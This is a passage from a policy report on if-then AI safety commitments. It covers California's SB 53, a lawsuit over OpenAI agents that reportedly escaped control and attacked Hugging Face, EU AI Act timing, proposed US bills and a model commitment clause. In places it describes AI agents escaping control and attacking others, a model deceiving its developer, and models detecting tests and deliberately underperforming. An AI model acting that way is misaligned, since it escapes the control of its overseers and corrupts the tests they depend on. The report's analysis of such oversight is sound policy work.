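The new framework complicates the argument that these laws reward weak promises. It covers the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests that a required list of topics led OpenAI to promise more than it had before. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune how much choice SB 53 leaves to companies: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

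California has not announced a penalty for either alleged breach. In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

### California sued OpenAI under older laws

The state acted after a more serious event in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

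The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 could still matter in the case.

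SB 53's definitions fit the attack badly. A loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which generally means a risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A costly attack that hurt nobody might therefore not trigger even the duty to report. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

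### The EU rejected a start date that depended on standards

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. Many of these rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an automatic trigger. Once it confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, the rules would take effect six months later for uses such as hiring and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. Even without that confirmation, they would take effect by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

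For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the support was ready, the duties for hiring systems would have begun on 1 July. If it had waited until September 2027, the December backstop would have applied.

The Commission argued that companies would face unnecessary costs and uncertainty if the duties began before the standards existed. The Parliament and the Council accepted a delay but wanted fixed dates, so that companies would know when to comply. Under the Commission's proposal, a company might have had only six months' notice. A conditional date could also have given people who wanted a delay a reason to slow work on the standards, although the backstops limited how much time they could gain.

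The amendment turned the two backstops into the start dates. This made the dates certain, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready, and they will start even if the standards are not. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review. The original duties would have begun six days later if the legislators had not agreed in time.

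### Bills in Congress would let officials block models

The United States has no comparable federal law, but members of Congress have proposed several. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, which would reverse the usual default. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most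 of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would be a fully automatic trigger, because each would rely on officials to judge whether to stop a model. Another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, focuses on the organisations that large developers hire to audit them. The federal government would license and oversee these auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026).

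## How should an if-then AI commitment be written so that it holds?

The bills in Congress would let officials decide whether to stop a model. A drafter who wants to settle more of that decision in advance has to choose an indicator, thresholds, a consequence, and rules for suspending and revising them. The older triggers offer some evidence on each choice, though AI differs from budgets and prices in important ways.

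AI commitments lack several advantages of legal triggers tied to budgets or prices. Drafters can use decades of economic data to check how often a threshold would have applied, but dangerous AI capabilities are new and can change within months. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, a problem that price indices don't have. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas a government can repay what it borrowed. A developer that stops alone may mostly help its rivals, while a country that keeps its debt low usually benefits whatever its neighbours do.

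### Someone other than the developer should run the test

The false or late figures from Argentina, Greece and American banks strongly support taking measurement away from the developer. There is less evidence that independent measurement solves the problem.

Anyone could check Argentina's prices on supermarket websites, but outsiders need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so the commitment has to guarantee them access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some.

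*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes splitting the testing between private firms and government. Accredited private firms would run standard benchmarks, which require only an ordinary user's access. Government bodies with security clearance would run tests that involve a model's inner workings. Some developers reply that they know best how to get good performance out of their own models. The evaluator can use that knowledge and still decide how many attempts and tokens each test gets.

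The indicator could also be something other than capability, such as how a company divides its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose this division, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that research to improve capabilities use no more than 15 percent of a company's computing power. The paper's example company uses 64 percent, so the cap would cut that share by more than three quarters.

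Leicht (2026) finds in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that such limits are easy to measure but fairly easy to game. A company could record capabilities research as safety research, much as European governments could record subsidies as share purchases. A percentage cap also allows more computing power as the company grows. If the company's total computing power quadruples, 15 percent of the new total is 60 percent of the old one, almost as much as it used before the cap. Audited computing figures are therefore more useful alongside capability tests than in place of them.

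### The warning point depends on how long safeguards take

The American bank rules often took effect only shortly before a bank failed. This evidence covers hundreds of banks, so the danger of a late trigger is well established. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) warns of the same danger in rules that stop only dangerous models. A driver heading for a cliff should not wait until the edge to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

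A commitment therefore needs a warning point, at which the developer starts building safeguards, and an action point, at which those safeguards must be working. The gap between the two must leave enough time to build them. China's circuit breaker suggests another reason for a wide gap, because traders rushed to sell between two levels that were close together. A developer nearing a limit on research might rush in the same way. The evidence for this is weak, because China's breaker lasted only four days and nobody has observed such a rush among AI developers.

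Bank regulators could use past failures to set their thresholds. AI has no comparable record, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the damage from each success. If criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent adds $25 million, bringing the total to $45 million.

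If limiting the model to vetted customers cut the extra harm to a fifth, that harm would be only $5 million. The action point can therefore be higher for restricted access than for general release. It should be lowest for published weights, since users can remove the safeguards. But the paper's inputs are largely assumptions, so the formula is more useful for showing where people disagree than for setting a threshold.

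### An unclear result should trigger the safeguards

Expiry dates in laws show that it matters what happens when nobody acts. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records partly because the legal power used for it would otherwise have lapsed. The evidence is mixed, though, because legislators often postpone an automatic outcome they dislike.

For AI, Scholefield and colleagues set out two positions on who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, and would design them by starting from an ideal experiment and working back to a practical one. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. They accept that developers cannot yet meet the ideal standard, which would include explaining how a model reaches its conclusions.

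Whether an unclear test result triggers the commitment should depend on the consequence. An unclear result is reason enough to install a filter, but it should lead at most to a pause of fixed length. If unclear results led to indefinite pauses, current tests would stop nearly every strong model.

### The first consequence should be short and fixed

Congress cancelled or reduced most of its harshest automatic cuts, while American traders have accepted 15-minute halts. Most of the evidence on harsh penalties comes from one legislature, but it is consistent across several laws. AI companies' commitments to halt development fit the same pattern. None has stopped a developer, although *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a count by METR in which eight of twelve company policies stated conditions for halting development.

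Amodei's proposed law includes a provision closer to a trading halt. A developer would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's 14-day experiment is a short version of this.

Larsen and Dean estimate how much time various measures would gain, as does Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

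| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" |

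The estimates suggest that making every model wait gains more time than delaying training once, but they are highly uncertain, use different end points and come from the AI Futures Project, which wants AI research paused as soon as possible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

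A small consequence is easier to defend in a budget, where legislators can correct a mistake the next year, than in an AI commitment, where the first harm may be irreversible. The commitment should therefore ban publishing the model's weights from the start. Other restrictions can start small and be repeated until the safeguards work, but they should not build up into one huge demand, as the postponed cuts to American doctors' fees did.

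### A suspension needs an outside decision and a way back

The German and Swiss debt brakes are the best models for an if-then AI commitment. Germany's constitutional court required that an emergency actually cause the extra borrowing, and Switzerland keeps emergency spending on its books until the government offsets it. These cases show that careful wording can restrain a government, but both countries have strong institutions and gave themselves many years to make up for their pandemic borrowing.

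AI developers want escape clauses mostly because of their rivals. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company set itself a speed limit, with an exception if complying would put it behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". It is hard to demonstrate that a competitor is less cautious when companies keep their best models secret.

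Under METR's early description of scaling policies, a company using the exception was to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the evidence would be less clear than METR expected. A company could at least disclose what it knows, and someone outside the company should decide whether that is enough.

Unlike emergency borrowing, which a government can offset later, a theft of model weights while security rules are suspended cannot be undone. The escape clause should therefore let the developer suspend the wait but keep the security rules in force.

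### A looser threshold should apply only to later models

The point limits on American stock exchanges became too tight because nobody adjusted them as the market rose. Switching to percentages solved the problem, but no equivalent exists for AI. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed computing thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with reviews ranging from once a year to every couple of months.

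As training becomes more efficient, the same capability takes less computing power. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today will take about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after. A threshold meant to catch that capability would have to fall, even though more models are already crossing the existing threshold as training runs grow.

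Revisions also raise suspicions of gaming, as with Argentina's base year and Anthropic's research threshold. A rule that applied tighter thresholds immediately, but looser ones only to models whose training had not yet begun, would remove that suspicion.

### The test should expire, but the duty should not

Expiry dates made Congress reconsider laws mainly when reformers were willing to let them lapse. A developer that disliked its commitment would be happy to see it lapse, so an expiry date on the whole commitment would weaken it.

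Capability tests, on the other hand, become outdated within months. If a test expired and every later result counted as unclear until a new test was ready, the developer would have a reason to help replace it. This idea is untested, and the EU chose fixed dates when it could have tied its high-risk rules to the progress of standards.

### A model clause

The following clause covers hacking, for which a usable test exists. A body other than the developer appoints the evaluator and the review panel for fixed terms, and the developer cannot remove them.

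1. The evaluator tests every new frontier model before the developer uses or releases it, and every three months afterwards. It makes ten attempts at the 32-step simulated network, with 100 million tokens each, and publishes the result.
2. If the model averages eight steps, the developer must build the safeguards listed in the annex within six months.
3. If the model completes the attack once, the developer may release it only with those safeguards and may not publish its weights. The developer may not use it to improve other models for 60 days, a period that repeats until the safeguards work.
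4. If there is no result, or the evaluator cannot rule out that the model could complete the attack, section 3 applies.
5. The panel may suspend the 60-day wait for up to 90 days if it publishes evidence that a rival has released a model past this point without comparable safeguards. A rival acting under its own suspension does not count. The developer adds the days it skipped, up to 60, to its next wait.
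6. The panel may tighten this clause at once. A looser version applies only to models whose training starts after its publication.
7. The test expires after six months unless the panel renews it. Until it does, section 4 applies.

The warning point is eight steps because Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps, and Mythos Preview completed the attack less than five months later. Most leading models can probably complete it now, so a commitment made today would need a harder network. The numbers here only illustrate how the parts of the commitment fit together.

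#### A clear crossing

Suppose a model completes the attack in six of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview did. The developer then needs working filters and stronger security before release, and it cannot use the model for capabilities research for 60 days. If the warning came early enough, the safeguards should be nearly ready, and the main new burden is the 60-day wait to use the model for research.

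The easiest way around the clause is to deny that a model is new. A developer could improve its model in many small steps, each too minor to count. In the estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every such step. A developer could also have the model write training data for a smaller model and continue its research with the smaller one. The drafter could cover both tricks, but the evaluator would then have to inspect training records as well as test results.

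#### An inconclusive test

Now suppose the model reaches step 31 in several attempts but never finishes. Ten failures could still be bad luck, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the model is able to finish. The developer must add the safeguards and wait 60 days, and can then use the model with the safeguards in place.

Another 20 attempts would help if the failures were due to chance, but not if the model recognised the network and stopped on purpose. A model with a 20 percent success rate would fail all 30 attempts only about 0.1 percent of the time, though one with a 5 percent rate would still do so 21 percent of the time. A developer could exploit the uncertainty by giving the evaluator poor tools, or by pressing it to rule out more than it can. Once every strong model gives an unclear result, the 60-day wait will apply to all of them and permanently slow developers down.

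#### A rival that crosses without safeguards

In the third case, a rival releases a model that completes the attack and has no filters. The developer's own model has also passed the action point. That model must still have filters and strong security, but the developer can ask the panel to suspend the wait. The panel can test the rival's model because it is publicly available. If the panel agrees, the developer can start its research at once, but its next wait will be up to 60 days longer.

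The developer might object that its filters now prevent little harm, since criminals can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's framework allows for this argument, using the term "marginal risk". The argument has some force, but if every company accepted it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. A developer could also exaggerate the difference between its rival's safeguards and its own. The clause offers no relief if the rival is secretly ahead. If the rival has published its weights, the panel may face a new request every 90 days.

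A developer could always replace a promise it made voluntarily, so section 6 would need a law or an enforceable contract behind it.

### Public goals and risk reports may achieve more

Karnofsky helped devise if-then commitments but came to prefer public goals and regular risk reports. He thinks a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, like blocking dangerous biology requests. Protecting weights from state-backed hackers within two years was not achievable, so Anthropic's staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came. Karnofsky compares setting targets to running, where aiming for a personal best produces a faster time than aiming for a world record.

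In his account, the old policy achieved more through shared public goals than through the threat of a pause. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, staff often objected to proposed changes because the company would have to explain them in the next report.

Karnofsky also worries that a fixed promise can misdirect effort. Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have led it to neglect duller security work. People who must meet a requirement they find unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. A company can revise a public goal when it finds a better use for the effort.

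Good practices may spread this way too. Outsiders can compare companies' reports, and legislators find it easier to require what developers already do. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

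The older record partly supports Karnofsky. Euro countries made more realistic budget forecasts if an independent body also published forecasts. But Congress ignored the Medicare funding warning for years, and bank regulators often did little about banks on their watch list. Disclosure seems to help most when someone is ready to act on it.

Karnofsky also expects companies to assess risks more honestly when an unwelcome finding does not force them to stop. Anthropic's August 2026 report is a counterexample, because the company played down a close call even though it no longer had a promise to pause. Investors, customers and regulators gave it other reasons to play down the incident.

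His argument is convincing against one company promising to stop indefinitely. It is much weaker against a duty to install filters or wait 60 days, because a company can do both without abandoning its business. A developer can also set public goals for work that is too uncertain to promise.

### Some duties should bind every developer at once

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

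Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

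A federal law would remove most of the need for a rival exception among American companies, but judging a model would still be difficult. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue. Dangerous work might then go ahead with official approval. Westover would rather restrict AI research now, for instance by banning the use of models less than six months old.

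Lifland agrees that disputed judgments are unavoidable but would still let the government block models, because the companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public interest themselves. Leicht favours combining resource limits, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence, and warns that politicians may simply shut down a laboratory or two if no workable method exists when they become alarmed.

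American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which governments could sign before they agree on when AI will become dangerous. Public AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and revise it over time. They would test models above the threshold during development, and accredited auditors would check the developers' security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make sure that development paused.

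The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and unlike some earlier proposals, it would not exempt an international research laboratory. Both the United States and China would need to join. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Governments would use customs and financial records, satellite images and inspections to look for hidden training, and perhaps later devices built into chips.

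The EU's fiscal rules are the closest older parallel, and they are discouraging. Germany and France escaped sanctions because national governments had to enforce the rules against one another. The proposed treaty would also leave enforcement to its members, and its two most important members would be the hardest to punish. Linking the treaty to trade might help. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had a means of enforcement. Under one proposal, countries that met the standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not.

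A treaty might also stop constraining governments as AI improves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Making a promise public means a government loses more by breaking it, but the promise reassures others only if that loss exceeds the gain. If a government would lose 10 units and gain 5 by breaking a promise, rivals can believe the promise. If better AI raises the gain to 50, they no longer can. A new government may also want different things from the one that signed.

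The same reasoning applies to a treaty on AI development, because the more powerful the next model would be, the more a country gains by building it in secret. Countries therefore have a reason to agree on inspections and penalties early, while they would gain less by cheating. Patell and Guest add that uncertainty makes reassurance easier, since countries may accept weaker guarantees when they are unsure whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage.

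People who want a treaty disagree about whether one company should pause first. Westover thinks a pause now that hurt the company would prove it was serious and make coordination much easier. Karnofsky expects that it would make the company look deluded and encourage its rivals, though he accepts that a lone pause could make sense in other circumstances. No leading developer has tried a long pause, so neither can cite a real case.

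AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with American regulation and extend it internationally. That order makes sense because a country that already inspects its own developers has something to offer in negotiations. Until then, a company can bind itself to filters, security measures and a short delay. A company's promise to stop training indefinitely is unlikely to hold unless its main rivals are under the same rule.
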